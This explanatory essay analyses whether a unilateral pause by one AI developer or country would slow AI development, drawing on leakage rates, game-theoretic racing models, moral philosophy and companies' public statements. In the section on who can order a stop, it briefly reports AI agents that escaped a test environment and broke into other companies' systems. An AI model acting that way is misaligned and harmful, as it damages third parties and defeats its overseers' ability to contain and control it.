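# How movable talent, copyable model weights and rentable computing power limit any one actor's ability to stop AI development

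## What AI development needs and what it means to stop it

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A unilateral stop occurs when one such developer, or one government, halts, pauses or slows this work without binding anyone else. The usual motive is a fear that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them or prevent their misuse. The effect of a stop depends largely on whether others can use the developer's resources. Its researchers can join a rival, the owner of its computing power can find another customer, and other people may already have copies of its models. The work mostly continues elsewhere if rivals quickly take up all these resources, but the stop delays it if they take up only some of them or need a long time to do so.

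### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and modify the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets a model's weights in stages. Staff first collect and clean a very large body of text, code and images. In pre-training, the developer feeds this material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement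 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a human judge rewards the better attempts. Post-training needs less compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) and more human labour than pre-training. Since early 2025, developers have gained more from post-training, and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer, than from model size alone.

Most frontier developers keep the details of training secret, so the best-documented example comes from just below the frontier. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly everything about how it made six models. The largest has about 375 billion weights. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then on 1.9 trillion more from more carefully chosen sources. Post-training took 13.3 days. The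 team trained five versions by reinforcement learning, each for one field such as search or scientific reasoning, merged them into a single model in a few minutes, and corrected the remaining weaknesses with worked examples. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a related method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trains specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then uses distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

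Researchers matter most before pre-training starts. Pre-training uses most of the compute, and a mistake there can waste a lot of it, so the K2 Team settled its main choices in advance through small experiments. In one, the team halved the amount of text processed in each training step on three small models. All three fitted their training data better, but on new text two improved slightly and one got slightly worse. The team still halved the amount for its largest model. Much of AI research consists of such judgments, and some of the skill behind them is tacit knowledge, which people have but documents do not fully record.

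Such experiments also use a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it found the same pattern at other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems taking over more of the work of building their successors, and the company now tracks how much of its research AI performs. To the extent that AI can do this work, a company with spare chips can use them for research it once had to hire people to do.

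Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training because the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions or carries out tasks. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a single copy, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Serving around a billion users takes far more. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. Because training and inference are separate, a company can end its training runs and keep selling its product, and anyone who obtains its weights can run the model without paying to train it.

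### Rival and non-rival inputs

AI development needs both rival and non-rival goods. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once, as with a bread recipe.

A researcher's working time is rival, meaning that only one employer can use it at a time. When an engineer changes employers, the old employer loses that engineer's labour and the new one gains it, although code and trained colleagues stay behind. Chips are rival too, since a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. They change users far more easily than people change employers, because they don't need to be recruited or given time to settle in. In principle, a chip's owner can switch it from one customer to another overnight, though long contracts often prevent this. The cluster that trained the K2 models also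 served other projects, with software ranking the jobs in the queue. When a training run ends on a cluster like that, its chips go to the next job.

Data, methods and weights are non-rival, meaning that one developer can use them without leaving less for others. Routine engineering also produces many copies of the weights, even when nobody means to share them. The K2 Team, for example, saved its models about every 250 training steps so that it could recover from failures, which comes to some 1,800 saves during pre-training for the largest model. The team deleted most of them over time, kept roughly one in twenty, and copied completed ones to Amazon's cloud storage. The final weights take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary external hard drive. This matters to governments because, according to Barnett, nobody has yet found a way for a developer that deletes a model in good faith to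 prove to outsiders that no copy survives.

A company can keep non-rival inputs from outsiders for as long as its weights stay on guarded servers and its methods stay secret. If that protection fails, the loss is permanent. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, cannot recall it. Non-rival inputs also depend on rival ones, since weights are useless without chips, and a published method may need an experienced person to make it work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient. Barnett adds that the number of researchers able to advance the frontier is still fairly small.

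A developer that stops can therefore keep its chips and staff from rivals for as long as it holds on to the idle chips and keeps paying the staff. It cannot prevent rivals from using methods they already know, but it can stop producing new methods for them to learn.

### Who can order a stop

Executives have the most direct control because they assign staff, divide compute and decide what to release, and they can act within hours. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But an executive's orders do not bind employees who resign or affect weights the company has already published.

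A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can approve a sale or a closure, but it needs managers to carry out its decisions. Investors have even less direct control. Unless they hold enough votes to change the board, their main power is to refuse more money. That refusal would take time to have an effect, but the effect would be severe, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

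Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that other companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Subject to its contract, a provider could cut a developer off and halt whatever the developer runs on its machines. But the provider would have no control over the developer's staff, and a developer with several providers could move some of the work to another. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and the developer may have no control over those chips. At Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, a parent company allocates the compute, so the same management controls the laboratory and its chips.

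A government can bind every company on its territory at once, which no company executive can do. A serious attempt to stop AI development might resemble the scheme Barnett examines, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. Barnett thinks the research restrictions would become necessary within months, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. A national halt that other states do not join is still unilateral, and the government has only indirect means of influencing development abroad, such as the US limits on chip sales to China.

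### Five acts that people call stopping

The broadest kind of stop would halt all research, including the small experiments that produce new methods. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours something close to this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It is difficult to decide which research to stop, because safety research uses many of the same people, chips and models as research on making AI more capable.

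A halt to large training runs is narrower, because experiments and post-training of existing models continue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, assessed a proposal to set limits by pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. That measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could respect a limit on pre-training and still improve its models considerably. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a training delay at Anthropic, which concerned pre-training.

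Withholding a release stops even less of the development. The developer has already learned how to build the model and can use it internally, including for research on the next one, and a thief can still steal it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software.

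Slowing AI development means continuing it at a lower rate, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he does not want to halt training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that slows down by cutting the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and giving 51% to serving customers. The chips stay busy and keep earning money, so the company has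 less reason to give them up than it would in a full halt. In Barnett's view, however, a government needs largely the same monitoring to enforce a slowdown as to enforce a halt.

Closing is the most complete way for a company to stop its own AI development, but it also gives up the most control over what happens to the company's resources. The staff need new jobs, the cloud providers need new customers, and the code and weights become property that someone may buy. A company that pauses development but continues to pay its researchers and rent its chips keeps them away from rivals, at a monthly cost that closing would avoid.

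### The field in late 2026

The main US developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, all of which have published open-weight models. The distance between developers is usually measured as a lead, the number of months since the leading developer was where a follower is now. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. Amodei runs Anthropic and was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, which short leads make more convincing. But others outside the companies put the gap with China in a similar range. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee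 in April 2026 that China's best models trailed American ones by several months or more.

Compute may be a better measure of a country's lead in AI than months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that the US would keep this advantage even if it lost a few months of research. If two American companies rent from overlapping sets of cloud providers, neither has a comparable advantage over the other.

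## The argument that a lone stop moves the work elsewhere

Politicians and company leaders who oppose stopping alone usually give the same reason, which is that somebody else would carry on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied it to the whole country in September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had already applied it to companies in January. If one company does not build powerful AI, wrote Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "others will do so nearly as fast". Both men were shortening a longer argument, which has four premises:

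1. Other actors want to continue.
2. They are able to continue, or become able with the staff, compute and know-how that the stopping actor sets free.
3. Law and contracts do not keep those inputs from them.
4. Losing the stopping actor's own contribution slows the field less than the transfer speeds it up.

If all four premises hold, a unilateral stop affects who builds the next models more than whether or when anyone builds them. Bessent's remark covers only the first premise.

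### Objections to the premises

The main reason to doubt the first premise is that much of the will to continue depends on rivals continuing. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Its text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to help develop the means for everyone to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. If companies race mainly because their rivals do, each company that stops gives the others less reason to race.

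But one determined rival may be enough to keep the rest going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), this was because none could be confident the others would follow. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about joint pauses, arguing that governments keeping an agreement could not force a large and powerful government to keep it too. I think this reply shows that a lone stop would rarely end a race. It doesn't show how hard the remaining actors would race, which is a question for formal models.

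Amodei supports the second premise by calling the formula for building powerful AI "incredibly simple", to the point that it almost emerges by itself from data and computation. But following is easier than leading. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Other developers saw that the approach worked and put far more resources into it. A rival that needs only a few months to catch up with a leader may need much longer to go further without one. Amodei partly concedes this. In November 2026, while defending Anthropic's decision to compete at the front, he wrote, "Being ahead also accelerates the field."

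Defenders of the second premise can answer that the frontier has several leaders, so if one US company stops, the others still have their own research programmes and followers still have someone to imitate. This answer works well for a single company but less well for a stop by the whole United States, because the remaining developers would be further behind and have much less compute.

The third premise depends partly on whether the stopping actor keeps its staff and chips or lets them go. Even a company that keeps paying its staff may lose some of them, because people who joined to build frontier models may not stay long after that work stops. The premise is therefore weak for a pause of a few weeks and much stronger for a closure.

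The law can do more between countries, and Amodei's strategy relies on that. In his January essay he proposes that democracies slow autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use the time gained to build AI more carefully. If this works, the third premise is false between those two groups of countries, at least for chips. Amodei can consistently hold that a lone company's stop would be futile but that a group of countries could safely slow down somewhat, but only if the export controls work.

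The fourth premise seems to me the least certain. Researchers who change employers now leave behind an AI system as well as code and colleagues. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) includes a poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower. Anyone who left would have to use the new employer's model instead. The company that stopped would also stop producing methods for others to learn from.

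But the same automation could make transfers easier. Favaro and Clark write that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. If they are right, the transfer will depend less on people and more on chips, which are easily reassigned to new users. Rivals would also win customers from a company whose models had fallen behind, and could spend the extra revenue on more chips.

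### The leakage rate

Climate economists measure this kind of problem with the leakage rate. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some production may move abroad. The leakage rate is the rise in foreign emissions that the tax causes, divided by the fall in emissions at home. For AI, it is the share of the work one actor gives up that other actors then do because it stopped. Work that rivals would have done anyway does not count, so the leakage rate can be zero even if rivals continue at full speed.

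An example with invented numbers shows how much the leakage rate matters. Suppose that all developers pool their efforts and are 18 months from some dangerous capability, and that one laboratory, which supplies a third of the total effort, then stops for good. Speed is proportional to the square root of effort, so doubling the effort makes progress about 41% faster. (Returns diminish in this way when researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results.) If L is the leakage rate, written as a fraction, the remaining effort is 1 − ⅓ × (1 − L) of the original, and the time to reach the capability becomes 18 months divided by the square root of that number.

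| Leakage rate | Effort, compared with before | Speed, compared with before | Months to the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 82% | 22.0 |
| 60% | 87% | 93% | 19.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| 120% | 107% | 103% | 17.4 |

Somebody reaches the capability in every row, so "others will build it anyway" is true whether the stop causes a four-month delay or none. Anyone who wants to show that a stop is useless also has to address the leakage rate.

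Read literally, the fourth premise requires a leakage rate above 100%, as in the last row, where the transferred staff and chips achieve more after they move than before. That could happen if, for example, good researchers moved to a company with more compute per person. But the argument's conclusion requires a much lower rate. At 60% leakage, the field loses only about six weeks out of 18 months, and most people would agree that such a stop had more effect on who builds the technology than on when it is built.

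The results also depend on how speed is assumed to relate to effort. If speed were proportional to effort, the same stop would lengthen the path to 27 months with no leakage and to about 21 months with 60% leakage. A temporary stop would have a much smaller effect. Under the original assumptions, a three-month pause by the same laboratory would delay the field by about 17 days with no leakage and about six days with 60% leakage.

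Pooling is the least realistic assumption, since companies keep many of their methods secret. If they shared nothing, the date would depend only on the fastest developer. A stop by the leader would delay it by at most the leader's lead over the next company, and a stop by anyone else would not delay it. Real developers learn a good deal from each other without sharing everything, so they fall between the two cases.

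### Four conclusions that people draw

None of the four premises supports the conclusion that stopping alone is impossible, though Bessent said "can't" and the Axios report on the July petition described a consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". A company's executives can halt its training runs, and Favaro and Clark call a pause by one laboratory "achievable immediately". Showing that it is impossible would take a further premise about the consequences, such as that investors would replace any chief executive who tried it or that the company would fail. The pressure is large, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI, but "we can't" in these statements usually means that the speaker thinks the consequences of stopping would be too severe.

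A second conclusion, that a lone stop is ineffective, follows most directly from the premises, but only if the stop is meant to delay the whole field. A company might instead stop to repair a faulty model or secure its own systems, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into other companies' networks. The leakage rate has little bearing on whether such a pause works, and we also can't infer from it whether a pause would persuade other companies or governments to act.

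Some people go further and conclude that a lone stop is harmful, because less careful developers would take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that experts said a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The conclusion needs at least three more premises: that the company that stops is more careful than whoever replaces it, that the leader's care affects how safe AI turns out to be, and that the harm from losing that care outweighs the benefit of any time gained.

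The leakage rate can decide the last of these. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 10% if a careful company leads and 12% if its main rival does, and that each month of delay lowers the chance by one percentage point because safety research continues in the meantime. If the careful company stops, the rival takes the lead. With no leakage, the stop delays the field by four months, and the risk falls from 10% to about 8%. At 60% leakage, the delay is only 1.3 months and the risk rises to 10.7%, even though the rival is no more careless than in the first case.

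The fourth conclusion is that nobody has a moral duty to stop alone. It depends on an ethical premise, roughly that an act is wrong only if it makes the overall outcome worse. Philosophers have debated that premise for decades, mostly using weapons research as their example.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic has given the fullest account of why a frontier developer would decline to pause alone. Favaro and Clark write that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think the world lacks. If it let the least cautious actors catch up, it could leave everyone less safe. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a coordinated pause would require several well-resourced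 laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. It would also need agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Favaro and Clark mostly argue that a lone pause would be ineffective, but they also warn that it might be harmful. Their position marks a change for Anthropic. In February 2026 the company dropped the central commitment to pause in its safety policy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", which is a stronger claim than Favaro and Clark's view that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a joint one.

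Amodei's views have changed too. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was arguing for a slowdown and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. He still thinks one company can do only some things alone. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but he wants companies, and then governments, to coordinate limits on the rate of progress.

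He justifies acting first on safety practices by what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers until rivals copy them. When recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. This is slightly at odds with the claim that nobody would follow a lone pause. The best defence is probably that a rival can admit evaluators and still sell new models, but would lose more revenue by copying a long pause.

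OpenAI has instead argued from legitimacy, writing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. That argument would apply even if a lone stop didn't move work elsewhere.

Critics object that any laboratory could use Anthropic's argument as an excuse. Anthropic has called its existence "a calculated bet", in a statement that the legal publication Lawfare reproduced. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Felstead, who agrees that a single laboratory's pause would accomplish little, points out that each laboratory might believe itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei for in effect affirming a commitment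 to racing by saying that others will go ahead regardless.

The objection seriously weakens the argument. If five companies each continue because they think they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and each gives the others reason to believe that the work would go on without them. A company's belief that it is the most careful is therefore weak evidence that its stopping would do harm. Yet one of the five may well be right, and the argument could still hold for that company even though the others misuse it. Outsiders would need an independent way to tell which company is the most careful. A company could also state in advance what evidence about its rivals would lead it to stop. Anthropic's conditional offer partly does this, but it does not say what the company would do if one weak developer refused to join.

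Other critics focus on Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days before it published its essay, and interprets the call for a pause as a way to strengthen the company's market position. The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about itself more carefully, but it doesn't affect how much work would move to other developers.

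### "If I do not, someone else will"

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal, which would put the leakage rate of George's refusal above 100%.

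Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. By that standard George should accept, and Williams complains that utilitarians treat this answer as obvious. He thinks they leave out an idea he connects with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves rather than what others do. If Williams is right, even complete leakage would not settle whether a person may take part. An engineer who believes that frontier AI work is wrong would have a reason to refuse it whatever rival companies did.

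Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, defended the opposite starting point in a 1975 paper, which a Polish journal later republished as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He accepts that consequences decide the matter, but thinks people are far too quick to conclude that their own acts have no consequences.

Glover first considers acts that have only small effects. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the village again loses its whole lunch. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could perceive that fraction alone. By this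 principle, a company cannot dismiss a delay of six days just because it is short. But the principle does not help when somebody else does exactly the same work instead, because the total harm is unchanged.

When someone else would take a job that a scientist refuses, Glover considers the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Colleagues may think less well of the field when someone they respect refuses on principle. The scientist can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting the job and deliberately working slowly would require constant deceit, which Glover doubts people can confine to one part of their lives. Some effects also grow as they spread, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these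 spirals, and a single act can help start or stop one.

Glover acknowledges that side effects do not always favour refusing the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good overall by taking it. Glover also rejects the question "What if everyone did that?" as a test. Under a balance of terror, a state that considered only what would happen if every state disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed. The same objection applies to defending a lone stop in AI on the grounds that the world would be safer if all developers stopped.

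Some people refuse anyway, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. The principle is that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover thinks this gives too much weight to avoiding personal wrongdoing when other people may suffer as a result. The fairness objection is harder to dismiss this way. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, points out that leaving the work to others can be unfair even when it leaves them no worse off. Glover also judges an act separately from the person who does it. He admires those who refuse, and thinks their independence can "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", in the English wording that Stafforini quotes.

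Williams was sceptical of such side effects, which he thought people often invoke to make utilitarianism give a respectable answer. He did not believe that George's example would influence anyone, since George is not in a public enough position and other chemists have probably made up their minds. That reasoning does not apply to a frontier developer, because governments and competitors watch its decisions closely. But its managers would still need evidence that a refusal would change what others do.

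Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise looks odd if his case for continuing rests only on the four premises, because rivals would presumably continue in that case too. It makes sense if his case rests on the benefits of having a careful developer in front, since those benefits would disappear if care could no longer make AI safe. Anthropic would then be in roughly George's position, and its only reason to stay would be that a more zealous developer would replace it.

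## What formal models say about one actor holding back

If one developer stops, how hard the others race depends on their incentives, which researchers have studied with formal models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Disaster becomes more likely as the teams' enmity (how much each would hate to see another succeed) grows and, in most cases, as the number of teams grows. Suppose that enmity is at its maximum, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster with n teams is then 1 − 1/n, so it falls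 from 67% to 50% if one of three teams withdraws. If the two remaining teams know each other's capabilities, the chance goes back up to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a withdrawal would delay AI development.

### Three developers and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how development unfolds over time. Three equal developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for capability research only doubles the speed of progress.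 If the developers use half their compute for capability research, they finish the takeoff period in 18 months.

Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of one in three. The losers keep a smaller amount, the value of their existing business. The prize is a fraction π of everything at stake, and π is one half in the main example.

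A catastrophe at any one developer destroys all of this for all three. Each developer's work contributes a third of the total danger. Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months at each level. The value of a month, V, is the net fall in H from one more month of delay.

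A developer that considers slowing by a month on its own weighs three things:

1. The delay lowers the cumulative hazard by V/N, where N is the number of developers, because only one of the N programmes slows. The other developers benefit equally, but it ignores their gains.
2. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r.
3. It loses some of its chance of the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N.

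The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must have before a competing developer will slow down:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers and r at 0.25% a month, the first term is 0.75%. The second is 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule that set the same research share for every developer would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because the whole reduction in danger would count and slowing everyone equally would not change anyone's chance of the prize.

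Starting from the racing pace, a one-month delay by all three developers would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, but no developer gains by slowing alone. The common rule that maximizes the developers' joint profits would cut research to 0.06% of compute, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would be 47%. Developers would also slow to the joint pace if they published every finding immediately, because none of them could get ahead.

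### One developer holds back

Gan then makes one developer cut its research to 0.06% of its compute. The other two, still free to choose, reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the one developer cuts its research only to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, which is a similar share (30%) of the reduction from a common 10% limit.

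The restrained developer gives up about 50 percentage points of research compute, and its rivals together give up another 30, so the leakage rate is about −60%. But by Gan's formula for arrival dates, rivals that spend 35% of their compute on research are delayed only slightly, finishing in about 20 months instead of 18.

The risk falls much more than a two-month delay would suggest because the restrained developer no longer contributes its third of the danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. So roughly 14 of the 18 percentage points of reduction come from the developer's own programme becoming safer, and only four from the effect on its rivals. This makes sense if each company's systems could escape human control independently. If the danger comes mainly from whoever is furthest ahead, the model greatly overstates the benefit of one developer's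 restraint.

When one developer holds back, its rivals have a better chance of the prize and may speed up or slow down in response. If a rival's chance rises from a third towards a half, each month of head start adds more to that chance than before, because speed matters most when the outcome is most uncertain. This encourages the rival to hurry. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the same gain is smaller relative to what it would be risking. This encourages it to slow down, especially if the prize is large.

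For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each developer's existing business, and speed up if it is less. With two developers, the rival always slows. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three developers, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. The main example has a prize of exactly 3 times, so slight restraint by one of the three has no effect on the others, and only a large cut makes them slow. In a field of five, the same prize would make rivals want to speed up even if one developer stopped completely. (They couldn't do so in this example, because four or five competitors already spend as much of their compute on research as the model allows.)

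### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The developers in that model do not learn from one another. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes diffusion from a leading country to a follower. Each month, the follower advances by an amount a through its own research and closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, G, by learning from the leader, so its total speed is a + δG.

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

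dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is the follower's rate of learning from the leader divided by its own rate of discovery, both measured when the leader halted. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the lead in months was the gap divided by the follower's speed, G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is greater than 1 whenever there is any diffusion.

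If the lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, their ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion must then have supplied 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress, and δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 13% of the gap a month. The follower then catches up as follows:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
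| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up after six months. But as it approaches a leader that is no longer discovering anything, it has less and less to learn from it, so it must make the remaining progress almost entirely through its own research. This supports the objection in the previous section that following is easier than leading.

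Gan's calculation assumes the 12-month catch-up time, so it isn't evidence that a real follower would need a year. The AI Futures Project judged that the follower is four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up, and Gan calculated how much diffusion this would require. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress actually comes from diffusion.

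A fuller version of the model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. It gives a similar diffusion share, 81%, but implies that the follower's own research is very weak, equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that China has about a ninth as much AI compute as the US. If China used its compute equally well, its own research would run at about a third of the American speed, because speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan's results for better-equipped followers then suggest a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months. Two American companies are closer to this last case, so a company that paused alone would probably be caught sooner than the US would.

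### How far a leader can slow down

A leader that slows down without halting keeps producing things for the follower to learn. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap tends towards (ν − a)/δ. The leader stays ahead indefinitely if ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. If it goes any slower, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first. In the 12-month example, a is about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow by almost 80% and still stay ahead. But its lead would shrink, so it could not later halt for as long without being overtaken.

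In the fuller version, the minimum is surprisingly low. A leader that normally spends half its compute on research could stay ahead by spending only about 0.86%. This depends on the follower's research being so weak and on the assumption that speed falls only with the square root of compute. Even so, the 0.06% that was best for the three developers is below the minimum, and a leading country that adopted it would be overtaken after about 14 months. A rule that works well among a country's own companies can therefore fail if a foreign rival keeps going.

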